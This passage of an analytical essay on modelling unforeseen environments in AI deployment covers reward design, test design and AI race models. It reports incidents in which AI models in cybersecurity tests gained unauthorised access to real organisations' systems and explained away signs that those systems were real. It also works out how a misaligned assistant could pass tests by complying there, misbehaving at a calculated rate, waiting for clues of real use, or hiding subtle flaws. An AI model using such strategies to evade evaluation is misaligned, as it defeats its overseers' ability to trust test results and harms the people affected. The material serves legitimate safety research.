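Karni and Vierø derive the rule mainly from the assumption that if two plans have the same result in the new environment, discovering that environment should not change which plan someone prefers. This is reasonable unless the discovery is also evidence about the old environments. Suppose the developer hears about the payment software from a customer whose staff ignored all the instructions. The developer may conclude that its customers are less careful than it thought, and that the odds of benign to hostile are 8 to 2. Releasing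 is then worth -4 even without the new environment, so keeping the old ratio would be a mistake.

The rule also covers cases where people wrongly thought a link between familiar things was impossible. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but they had in effect assigned zero probability to a link between them.

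Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the theory to people who expect to make discoveries they can't yet imagine. The extended theory assigns such a person a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a value for consequences that nobody can describe. A catch-all branch needs both inputs, but the theory derives them from the person's own choices, so they can measure how worried a developer is about surprises but not how worried it should be.

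### A robot on unfamiliar ground

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar ideas to an AI system whose designer left something out. In the paper's example, Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so her reward function (a formula that scores the robot's behaviour) favours short routes and penalises grass. After release, the robot meets lava. The formula has no sensible score for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

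Their solution is for the robot to treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants instead of as a definition. It needs to know which environments she had in mind. The method assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the robot would do by Alice's true standards if it followed the written reward in those environments, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the true one. Because there was no lava in the environments she considered, V is the same whether she hates lava or loves it. Her formula therefore tells the robot a lot about grass and nothing about lava.

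Suppose each step lowers the score by 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava crossing being worth -10, 0 or +10 to Alice. A direct route takes 4 steps and crosses the lava once, while a detour takes 8 steps. On average the direct route scores -4 and the detour -8, so a robot that maximises its expected score drives through the lava. In the worst case the direct route scores -14, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason.

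They tested the method on simulated maps that were 5% lava, after Alice's stand-in had written rewards for maps without lava. When the robot had a separate sensor reading for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also did well when it had only 50 general measurements per square and the reward was a simple formula based on them. The task was much harder when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes classified lava as the target.

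The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also drive around a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer in such cases. A deeper limitation is that, although Alice can forget about lava, the robot's list of possible rewards must include something close to her true one. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no simple formula on its list would match what she wants.

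The follow-up paper *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by allowing a separate reward for each of several environments. The method combines these rewards by treating each one as evidence. The designer therefore provides more evidence about the environments somebody has thought of, but a feature absent from all of them is still unknown.

Rewards that work only in the situations their designers imagined are still a problem, although developers now also address them by repairing the training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged over 10% of them for faults, including broken tasks and tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating.

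### Tests that were not isolated

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their tests had run in an environment that was not on their list. The tests measured how well AI models could break into computer systems, so the companies switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on keeping the models away from real targets. OpenAI described its test setting as "highly isolated", but in July it disclosed that its models had got out and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

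This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models in six of the runs had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that provided the test environments had known about the connection.

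The evaluators' picture had branches for a model solving or failing the exercise in a sealed setting, but none for the exercise being connected to real systems. Under that picture, a model's attack on a target could count only as a test result, not as harm to somebody outside.

Anthropic's missing branch resembles the bowls of water in Panama. Everyone involved knew what an internet connection was but treated one as impossible here. A check before the tests could have revealed the connection. The OpenAI case is closer to a virtual move, because the models used a flaw nobody had known about. The evaluators could have allowed for "some unknown way out" but could not have checked for that particular flaw.

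The disclosures don't help much in estimating the probability of a catch-all branch. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but the runs were not independent draws. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and all four came from tests built by the same partner. We therefore can't infer much from the number of runs about how likely the next partner is to make a similar mistake.

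Some of Anthropic's remedies don't require this probability. In August, Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and it asked its partners to verify the isolation before every test. It also recommended telling models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the recommended wording still gives the right instruction, although the model does have internet access.

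Adding the missing branch is not enough to prevent harm. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic at first described its own incidents as mainly operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The company has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain.

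## When the AI can tell which environment it is in

In Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions described an exercise, but the systems the models attacked were real. Developers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise an exercise and behave better than it would in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily cut pollution. In a game model of this situation, the AI is one of the players, and the hidden fact is whether it is in a test or in use.

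### Why a good test requires forgetting

A good test puts testing and real use in one information set, so the AI must follow the same plan in both. The plan can be random, such as misbehaving one time in 100, but the rate must be the same in tests and real use.

In the release example, the benign and hostile points were on different branches, so only one of them could occur. A test and a later use are on the same path through the tree, because the AI is put into use after it passes the test. If the AI remembered the test, it would know that it had moved on, so the two points look the same to it only if it can't recall taking the test. Game theorists call this forgetting imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the older term absentmindedness for the special case where a player can pass through the same information set more than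 once.

Forgetting a test is easier to arrange for software than for people, who rarely forget an exam they have just taken. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) points out that a developer can run many identical copies of a system, or return it to its starting state after each test.

Forgetting changes which strategy is best. Suppose there is one test, and a misaligned AI gets 1 if it misbehaves in use and 0 otherwise. An AI with a memory complies in the test, misbehaves in use and gets 1. An AI without a memory gets 0 if it always complies, and also gets 0 if it always misbehaves, because it fails the test. If it tosses a coin each time, it has a 1/2 chance of passing and then a 1/2 chance of misbehaving, so it gets 1/4 on average. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a single player with perfect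 recall never gains by randomising, even when some information is hidden.

"Test or use" is also an odd kind of chance move, because the AI's strategy affects how many of its decisions are in real use. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 uses. If the AI always complies, 91% of its decisions are in real use. If it always misbehaves, the developer never releases it, so all its decisions are in tests. Tewolde and colleagues turn the tester into a chance move by fixing the probability of another test in advance, but the AI's strategy still has this effect.

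### What a perfect score means

Kovařík and colleagues apply these numbers of tests and uses to an AI coding assistant, which can comply by writing secure code or misbehave by writing code with a security flaw. The assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the company releases it only if it complies in all 1,000 tests.

If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random 1% of the time, its chance of a perfect score on 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned assistant always gets a perfect score. If the odds of misalignment were even before the tests, a perfect score lowers them to below 1 in 20,000.

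This reasoning fails if the misaligned assistant is strategic and always knows whether it is being tested. It complies in all 1,000 tests and then writes flawed code in all 10,000 uses. Since both types get perfect scores, the probability of misalignment stays at 50%. Tests can still prove that the assistant can do something, but not that it can't, because it may underperform on purpose.

If the strategic assistant can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour, p. It gets 1 for each use in which it misbehaves, u for each use in which it complies, and 0 if the company doesn't release it. It therefore maximises

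(1 - p)^1000 × [p + (1 - p)u] × 10,000

which is its chance of passing every test multiplied by its payoff from 10,000 uses.

Suppose the assistant gains nothing from complying in use, so u = 0. Its best rate p then maximizes (1 - p)^1000 × p. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 - p = 1,000p, so p = 1/1,001. At this rate the assistant passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1000, or about 37%, and if it passes, it writes flawed code in about 10 of its 10,000 uses.

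A perfect score here lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%, so it is much weaker evidence than it was with the fixed rate of 1%. Adding tests hardly changes this, because a misaligned assistant misbehaves less often to compensate and still passes about 37% of the time. But more tests do reduce the harm, and with 10,000 instead of 1,000, a misaligned assistant that passed would write flawed code about once.

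### How much depends on the AI's payoffs

For other values of u, the best rate is p = 1 - (1,000/1,001)/(1 - u), or zero if this is negative. It reaches zero at u = 1/1,001. If an assistant that always complies instead misbehaved with some tiny probability δ, it would gain δ(1 - u) per use, but its chance of passing would fall by about 1,000δ, reducing its expected payoff by 1,000δu per use. The loss is at least as large as the gain if u is 1/1,001 or more.

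| Value of complying in use (u) | Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing | Flawed outputs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The 37% is therefore a borderline case. An assistant that slightly prefers being shelved to being released and complying will almost certainly fail, while one that gets even a thousandth as much from complying as from misbehaving will never misbehave. In the second case, a perfect score is no evidence of alignment, but the company can safely release the assistant as long as it can't tell which environment it is in.

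The company must also be able to recognise every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", in which the misaligned assistant serves its goals as well as it can without any risk of detection, perhaps by writing flaws too subtle for the company to notice. The assistant prefers this to complying, so the value of pretending replaces u. If pretending is worth a tenth as much as open misbehaviour, the assistant passes every test and pretends in all 10,000 uses.

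These models can apply even if an AI does not reason about tests. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid fast-copying organisms, so they checked the copying rate during particular periods. The organisms evolved to copy quickly at all other times.

### Clues that give the environment away

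Real use is unlikely to look exactly like a test. Kovařík and colleagues take a version of the model from Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which the AI learns nothing about its environment from most inputs but occasionally sees proof of which one it is in. A misaligned AI complies when it sees proof of a test and misbehaves when it sees proof of real use. Its choice on all other inputs depends on how common each kind of proof is.

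Suppose again that complying is worth nothing to the AI, and that clues appear in 1% of real uses but never in tests. The AI can comply whenever it sees no clue, pass every test, and misbehave in the 100 real uses that contain a clue. In the formula above, the share of real uses with a clue has the same effect as u. With 1,000 tests, the AI therefore does best to wait for a clue if at least one in 1,001 real uses contains one.

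More tests then don't help, because the AI passes those too. They can even make the AI harder to catch. With 50 tests, the AI in this example would misbehave about 1% of the time when it has no clue which environment it is in, and the company would have a 39% chance of catching it. With 99 or more tests, the AI does best by waiting for a clue, and the company never catches it.

Clues in the tests have a different effect, because an AI that sees no clue can infer that it is more likely to be in use. If half of the tests contain a clue and real uses never do, the AI still passes 37% of the time but produces about 20 flawed outputs instead of 10. If more than about 999 in 1,000 tests contain a clue, the AI misbehaves whenever it sees none. Extra tests do help in that case, since each has some chance of containing no clue and catching the AI misbehaving.

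A clue can be as simple as the date. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

### Screening and disciplining

Chen and colleagues ask how well a developer can do if it designs the testing scheme itself. Their model fits the version of the release example in which Nature draws the AI's type, with the same odds and developer payoffs of +10 and -60. A misaligned AI gains R from behaving badly in use and loses 1 from behaving well, so it would rather stay unreleased than be released and behave well. They chose this preference as a worst case.

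The developer commits to a number of tests and a rule for when to release the AI. The AI knows both but can't tell the tests apart from each other or from real use. Chen and colleagues' main result is that, as the number of tests grows, the developer's expected payoff approaches the best possible given what a misaligned AI is willing to do.

A misaligned AI won't behave well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because if it did, release would make it worse off. The developer gains from releasing such an AI only if it behaves well at least 60/70 of the time, or about 86%, so both can gain from release only if R is above 6.

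If R is 6 or less, the developer should screen out misaligned systems by running as many tests as possible and releasing only after a perfect score. Suppose R = 3 and there are 10 tests. The misaligned AI's best plan is to behave well 68% of the time, which gives it a 2% chance of passing. The developer's expected payoff is 8.97, compared with 3 for releasing without tests. With more tests, the developer's payoff approaches 9, which is what it would get by knowing the AI's type and releasing only aligned systems. The misaligned AI behaves well more often as the number of tests rises, but never more than 75% of the time, so its chance of a perfect score falls towards zero.

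If R is above 6, the developer can do better by getting a misaligned AI to behave well most of the time than by withholding it. Suppose R = 9, so the AI is willing to behave well up to 90% of the time. The developer runs a very large number of tests, sets the passing score just under 90% good behavior, and releases any system that passes. A misaligned AI aims slightly above the cutoff and almost certainly passes. In use, it behaves well about 90% of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 60 = 3 to the developer. The developer's total is then 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, which is more than it would get by identifying and withholding every misaligned AI.

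### Which assumptions the result needs

Disciplining works only if the developer commits to its cutoff. An AI that behaves well 90% of the time is worth releasing, so a developer that could change its mind would release it even if it missed the cutoff. Once the AI expects this, it has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the developer can get at most 9, which it can still reach or approach with enough tests.

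Imperfect recall matters most when the developer can't commit. A developer can also draw the number of tests at random, so that even an AI with a memory has to guess whether it is still being tested. The draw is a chance move with odds that the developer sets. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the developer releases the AI after a perfect score, a misaligned AI with R = 3 does best to misbehave immediately, and the developer catches it 99% of the time. But if the draw is 0, the developer has to release the AI without testing it.

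Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who can reconsider gets no more from such a scheme than it would without tests, which is 3 in this example. An AI that has completed the longest possible series of tests knows that it is in use and misbehaves, so passing that series gives the developer no reassurance. The same reasoning then applies to the shorter series.

Screening can still work when clues are unreliable. If every clue the AI might see in use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, enough tests will catch almost every misaligned AI. A misaligned AI must sometimes misbehave after at least one kind of clue, because otherwise being released would leave it worse off. Over many tests, that clue will appear often enough to expose it.

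Chen and colleagues also assume that an AI gets nothing if the developer doesn't release it. If it expects the developer to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it has less to lose by failing and may be harder to discipline. The developer must also be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the result. Chen and colleagues give a mathematical proof as an example of work that is easy to check, but doubt that long-term planning is, though it may be worth much more.

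### How well AI systems recognise tests

Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models in *EvalDetectBench*, a project of LASR Labs with the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their score is roughly the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

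Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. But models do raise the subject unprompted, and the researchers cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such comments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training.

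Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a more serious case from a 2026 Anthropic report. An outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

A model may detect that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In every model, a simple formula applied to its internal activity separated test questions from real chats with a score above 70% on the same scale. Yet on 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it was aware of being tested. The few answers that did were only weakly related to the internal signal. Test questions also differ from real chats in style and subject, so the formula may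 have partly picked up those differences.

Evaluation awareness undermines a test only if it changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which behaviour did change. Explicit reasoning about being in a test could make models act covertly less often, and removing that reasoning could make them do so more often. The game models predict this pattern for a misaligned AI, but it doesn't prove that the tested AIs were planning ahead for release. Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse, if the model believes that nothing it does is real. Anthropic's models did something similar when they explained away signs that their targets were real.

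These measurements don't establish which game model applies. A score of 89% is compatible either with common but unreliable clues, in which case screening can still work, or with a few conclusive clues, which can make it fail. With 1,000 tests and u = 0, an AI needs conclusive proof in only one of every 1,001 real uses for waiting to be worthwhile, and 333 records of real use are too few to measure a rate that low.

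### Whether developers can make tests realistic

Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. Kovařík and colleagues suggest either making the tests fully realistic or restricting what the AI sees in deployment to match the tests. OpenAI's method of taking real conversations and having a new model write the next reply is a promising version of the first approach, because everything before the reply came from real use.

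However, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that conversations carry traces of the model that wrote them. Models from all three companies rated sessions with Claude models as more like real use than sessions with GPT or Gemini models, even when the rating model had rewritten the last nine messages. This matters less for a company that uses conversations with its own earlier models, as OpenAI did, but an outside evaluator may not have access to such conversations.

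Tests are harder to disguise when the AI is an agent that can examine its surroundings. Security researchers face the same problem with malicious software that looks for signs of an analyst's machine and hides its behaviour there. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin (2026) apply methods from malware analysis to AI. They recommend testing an agent in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. They also recommend letting it act in a realistic setting where it can't do permanent damage, treating attempts to probe that setting as a warning sign, and reassessing the agent at unpredictable times after release.

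Reassessment helps even if the AI can recognise real use. In the example with 100 revealing uses, suppose the company inspects a random 10% of all uses and withdraws the assistant after the first flaw it finds. The expected number of flawed outputs falls from 100 to about 10. Inspection after release works without fooling the AI, but the company must be able to recognise the flaws and tolerate some harm before it finds one.

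Testing an AI more thoroughly before release can backfire if the AI adapts to the tests. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), wider tests may shift misbehaviour to conditions that distinguish real use from tests, rather than remove it. The digital organisms adapted this way by copying themselves slowly only during the checks.

Chen and colleagues' result on unreliable clues suggests that developers should concentrate on features of real use that never appear in tests, because a misaligned AI can wait for one of them before misbehaving. Screening can still work if tests look artificial only some of the time. Developers can copy only the features they have thought of into their tests, so an incomplete list of environments is a problem here too.

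Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether tests will become more or less convincing as AI improves, because a more capable system can help evaluators write realistic tests but is also better at spotting them. Newer models score higher in *EvalDetectBench*, which suggests that detection is improving. These scores are weaker evidence about the best tests developers could build, since many tests in the collection were short questions and answers that don't look much like real use.

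## When the draw depends on what the players do

Test results can mislead a developer when the AI system behaves differently in real use, or when it behaves the same but its release changes how customers, competitors or attackers behave. In the second case, the odds of a hostile environment change, so a game model whose chance move keeps the old odds gives the wrong answer.

### What independence requires

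The draw is independent if the players' strategies do not affect the probability of any environment. Formally, p(e | σ) = p(e) for every e and σ, where p(e | σ) is the probability of environment e when the players use the strategies σ. Payoffs can still depend on the strategies. In the release example, the draw remains independent if a backup system cuts the loss in a hostile environment, but not if a measure makes a hostile environment less likely.

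The odds of the draw can depend on the players in three ways. They can depend on a visible action, such as how much effort a developer puts into safety. They can depend on responders, meaning people, firms or systems that adapt to the release in pursuit of their own goals. They can also depend on a player's whole policy, because something predicts what the player will do. A small change to the game tree can account for safety effort, but responders and predictors are harder to model.

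### Disaster odds that depend on safety effort

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Nature draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Finally, Nature decides whether the winner's AI causes a disaster, which happens with probability 1 - s, where s is the winner's safety level.

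A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 after any disaster, and 1 - e if another team builds a safe AI, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so this is the equilibrium safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

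When teams know more, the formulas are longer. At μ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more enmity increases the danger in this model, and more rivals usually do too. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety, and so does a leader that can see a close rival. Armstrong and colleagues also find, however, that extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

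The disaster is still a chance move, placed after the choice of safety level so that each level has its own odds. The modeller can also make the draw independent of the teams' choices by having Nature draw a number between 0 and 1 before the race, with all values equally likely, and counting a disaster if the number is above the winner's s.

The modeller has to assume how the odds depend on the action. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers both the case where only the winning team can cause a disaster and the case where either team can. If two teams each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the overall chance of avoiding one is 90% in the first case and 81% in the second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fixes the speed at which developers learn to make AI safe, and lists this as a limitation because developers could learn faster by investing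 more.

The benefit of coordination also depends on the assumed level of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a common rule for all developers would lower it to 5.8%, a reduction of 69 percentage points. If racing carries a 25% chance, the rule would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points.

### Folding the other players into Nature

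A modeller might hope to treat responders in the same way, by turning each of them into a chance move. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. A strategy gives the probability of each move a player might make at each information set.
2. If the strategies of all the other players are fixed, the probabilities of all their moves are fixed too.
3. The developer's expected payoff from any plan depends on the other players only through these probabilities.
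4. A chance move can have any fixed probabilities.

The developer can therefore replace everyone else with Nature, and each of its own plans will have the same expected payoff as before.

The argument is valid for finding a best reply to given strategies, and game theorists use it whenever they check an equilibrium. But it doesn't show that the odds would stay the same if the developer changed its policy, because the other players chose their strategies in reply to the current policy and may choose new ones.

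*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests its cars by having them drive carefully on some days and assertively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they cut in front of the cars on 20% of trips on both. A careful trip is worth 10 if nobody cuts in and 2 if somebody does, while an assertive trip is worth 8 and 4 respectively. Careful driving therefore averages 8.4 and assertive driving 7.2.

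The company therefore makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers know this, they cut in on 80% of trips, and the average falls to 3.6. If the company had made all its cars assertive, drivers would have cut in on only 10% of trips, for an average of 7.6. The company found the best reply to how people drove during the trial, but ranked the two policies in the wrong order. A longer trial would have made it more confident in that ranking without correcting it. These figures are invented, but Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars.

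Folding does work for reactions to what a car visibly does. If people cut in whenever they see a car brake early, this habit is part of their present strategy, so the trial would reveal it. The modeller could then represent it with odds that depend on the action, as in the race model.

### The Lucas critique

The classic statement of this problem comes from economics. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the way economists compared government policies. They estimated equations from past data on consumption, investment and prices, then put different policies into the equations to see what would happen. In general form, the equations were

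next state of the economy = F(y, x, θ, ε)

where y is the present state, x includes the policy, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the data. Comparing policies this way assumes that θ stays the same when the policy changes. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of people who were expecting the old policy. When they learn of a new one, they decide differently, and θ changes.

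One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, they partly mistake this for higher demand for their own goods and produce more. In simplified form,

output above trend = b × (actual inflation - expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and an economist with data from such years will find a stable link between inflation and output. But if the government tries to exploit this link by keeping inflation at 4%, people come to expect it and output returns to trend.

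The errors can be large. Lucas's rough calculation suggests that an investment tax credit that usually lasts about a year might have about 4.5 times the effect of the same credit when firms expect it to be permanent.

Lucas did not think this was much of a problem for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly. To compare policies, he proposed estimating how θ depends on the policy. He thought this was feasible only when the government follows a stable rule that people understand, since otherwise nobody can predict what they will expect.

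The critique shows that responses can invalidate a forecast, but not how large those responses are in a given case. Keynesian economists, for example, questioned whether the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

### From a pilot to a full release

In the release example, suppose the developer runs a pilot with 1% of users, estimates the chance of a hostile environment at 0.1, and so forecasts that full release will be worth 3. But a system that everyone uses is more rewarding to attack or manipulate, so full release raises the chance to 0.3. Full release is then worth 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 60 = 7 - 18 = -11.

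This can happen even if the people in the pilot are typical. The estimate of 0.1 was right for a pilot, and repeating the pilot would confirm it.

The developer needs the equivalent of Lucas's proposal, an estimate of how the odds depend on the size of the release. Suppose the chance of a hostile environment is 0.1 + 0.2s, where s is the share of users who have the system, and the payoffs are proportional to s. The forecast based on the pilot is 3s, which is highest at full release. The true value is 3s - 14s², which peaks at 0.16 when about 11% of users have the system and is negative above about 21%.

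If the developer knew this formula, it could treat the environment as a chance move that comes after the choice of s. But the formula only describes what responders do given their current costs and aims. If the developer strengthens its defences or changes what the system can do, it needs a new formula, and it can't get one from the old data without knowing why people responded as they did.

### Odds that depend on the policy itself

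In the car example, other drivers act on what they expect a car to do. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is an extreme case of this. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

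If the opaque box's contents were drawn independently of your choice, you should take both boxes, because you get $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. But people who take only the opaque box usually leave with far more. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between maximising expected payoff and the principle of dominance, which recommends an option that is better in every case.

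Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary model is enough if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, because the modeller can make the odds depend on the act. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about whether these are the right odds to use, since the act can't change what is already in the box.

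Bell and colleagues focus on a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any random choice the policy makes. They consider this more realistic for AI, because software can randomise, and someone with a copy can run it many times to estimate how often it takes each action. They define a Newcomblike decision process as one in which the rewards and the next situation can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action.

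In their simplified version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability q. The opaque box then contains 10 with probability q, and the other box always adds 5. Taking one box is worth 10q on average and taking both is worth 10q + 5, so for any given q the agent does better by taking both. But the policy as a whole is worth

q × 10q + (1 - q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

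According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), problems of this kind arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so others in that world can reason about it too. The predictor doesn't need goals of its own, because a mechanical rule can also make the reward depend on the agent's policy. In an example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates the agent to determine what it would have done if all its rewards so far had been zero, and rewards the agent only if it actually did the same thing.

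### What learning systems do in such environments

A common type of reinforcement learning system estimates the value of each action from experience and increasingly chooses the action that looks best. In the simplified Newcomb problem, the system finds that taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever its current policy. If it settles on a policy, that policy will therefore be to take both boxes, which is worth 5, even though always taking one box is worth 10.

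Bell and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If such a system keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose every action is the best available given that the policy is in place. They also prove that at least one exists whenever the environment changes smoothly with the policy, but it may be far from the best policy, as in Newcomb's problem.

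The system may also never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a person must choose between two cities, and Death has already gone to the one where he predicts the person will be. Tossing a coin gives an even chance of survival, and is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A system that nearly always picks the city it currently favours, and only occasionally explores, can't settle on a coin toss, so it keeps switching which city it favours.

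Another type of system chooses actions that seem better more often but keeps some randomness. In experiments with a variant of Death in Damascus, this type reliably learned the best policy if the randomness faded slowly enough. Bell and colleagues then constructed a problem with three actions in which it almost certainly never settles. The problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, but whenever the system comes close to that policy, learning pushes it away.

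These results concern simple learning methods, mostly in problems with a single repeated choice. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to where the car goes, not to the rule that steers it.

### Systems designed as if the world did not react

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that most AI research ignores such reactions. They identify three assumptions. Exogeneity, which is the same as independence of the draw, means that the environment doesn't depend on the system's policy. Stationarity means that real use resembles training and testing. Singleton framing means that developers treat the system as the only decision maker and everyone else as part of the environment.

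They call a change "endogenous non-stationarity" if other agents cause it by adapting to the system. The "train-test-deploy gap" is performance on historical data minus performance after others have adapted. In the pilot example, the gap is 3 - (-11) = 14.

A system is "self-undermining" if adjustments that improve its performance on historical data make its real performance worse. The release in the pilot example is self-undermining above 11% of users, because expanding it further raises the forecast but lowers the true value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens when other agents' responses are harmful and strong enough to outweigh the direct gain from the adjustment. Their proof does not establish how often responses meet that condition.

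Their evidence covers three channels of adaptation:

- In the behavioural channel, people change their habits or skills. They cite studies in which GPS users formed weaker mental maps and predictive text drew writers towards the suggested phrases.
- In the institutional channel, organisations change their rules. Online platforms have repeatedly revised their policies on AI-generated content, and users have looked for ways around each revision.
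- In the algorithmic channel, other software adapts. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and spammers have adapted to each change in how search engines rank pages.

These examples show that independence often fails, but not all of them show systems undermining themselves. Search spam does, because it makes the ranking less useful. But someone who can no longer navigate without GPS is no harder to guide than before, and may need the GPS more. High prices benefit the firms whose programs set them, at their customers' expense. A developer that assumes independence may therefore miss harm to others even when its own forecast is too pessimistic.

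Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a sufficiently capable AI could predict the responses and plan for them. A large release creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people may respond to the prediction itself. If each side models the other's model, the chain has to stop somewhere, usually by treating the other agents as fixed, which brings back the assumption that the prediction was supposed to remove.

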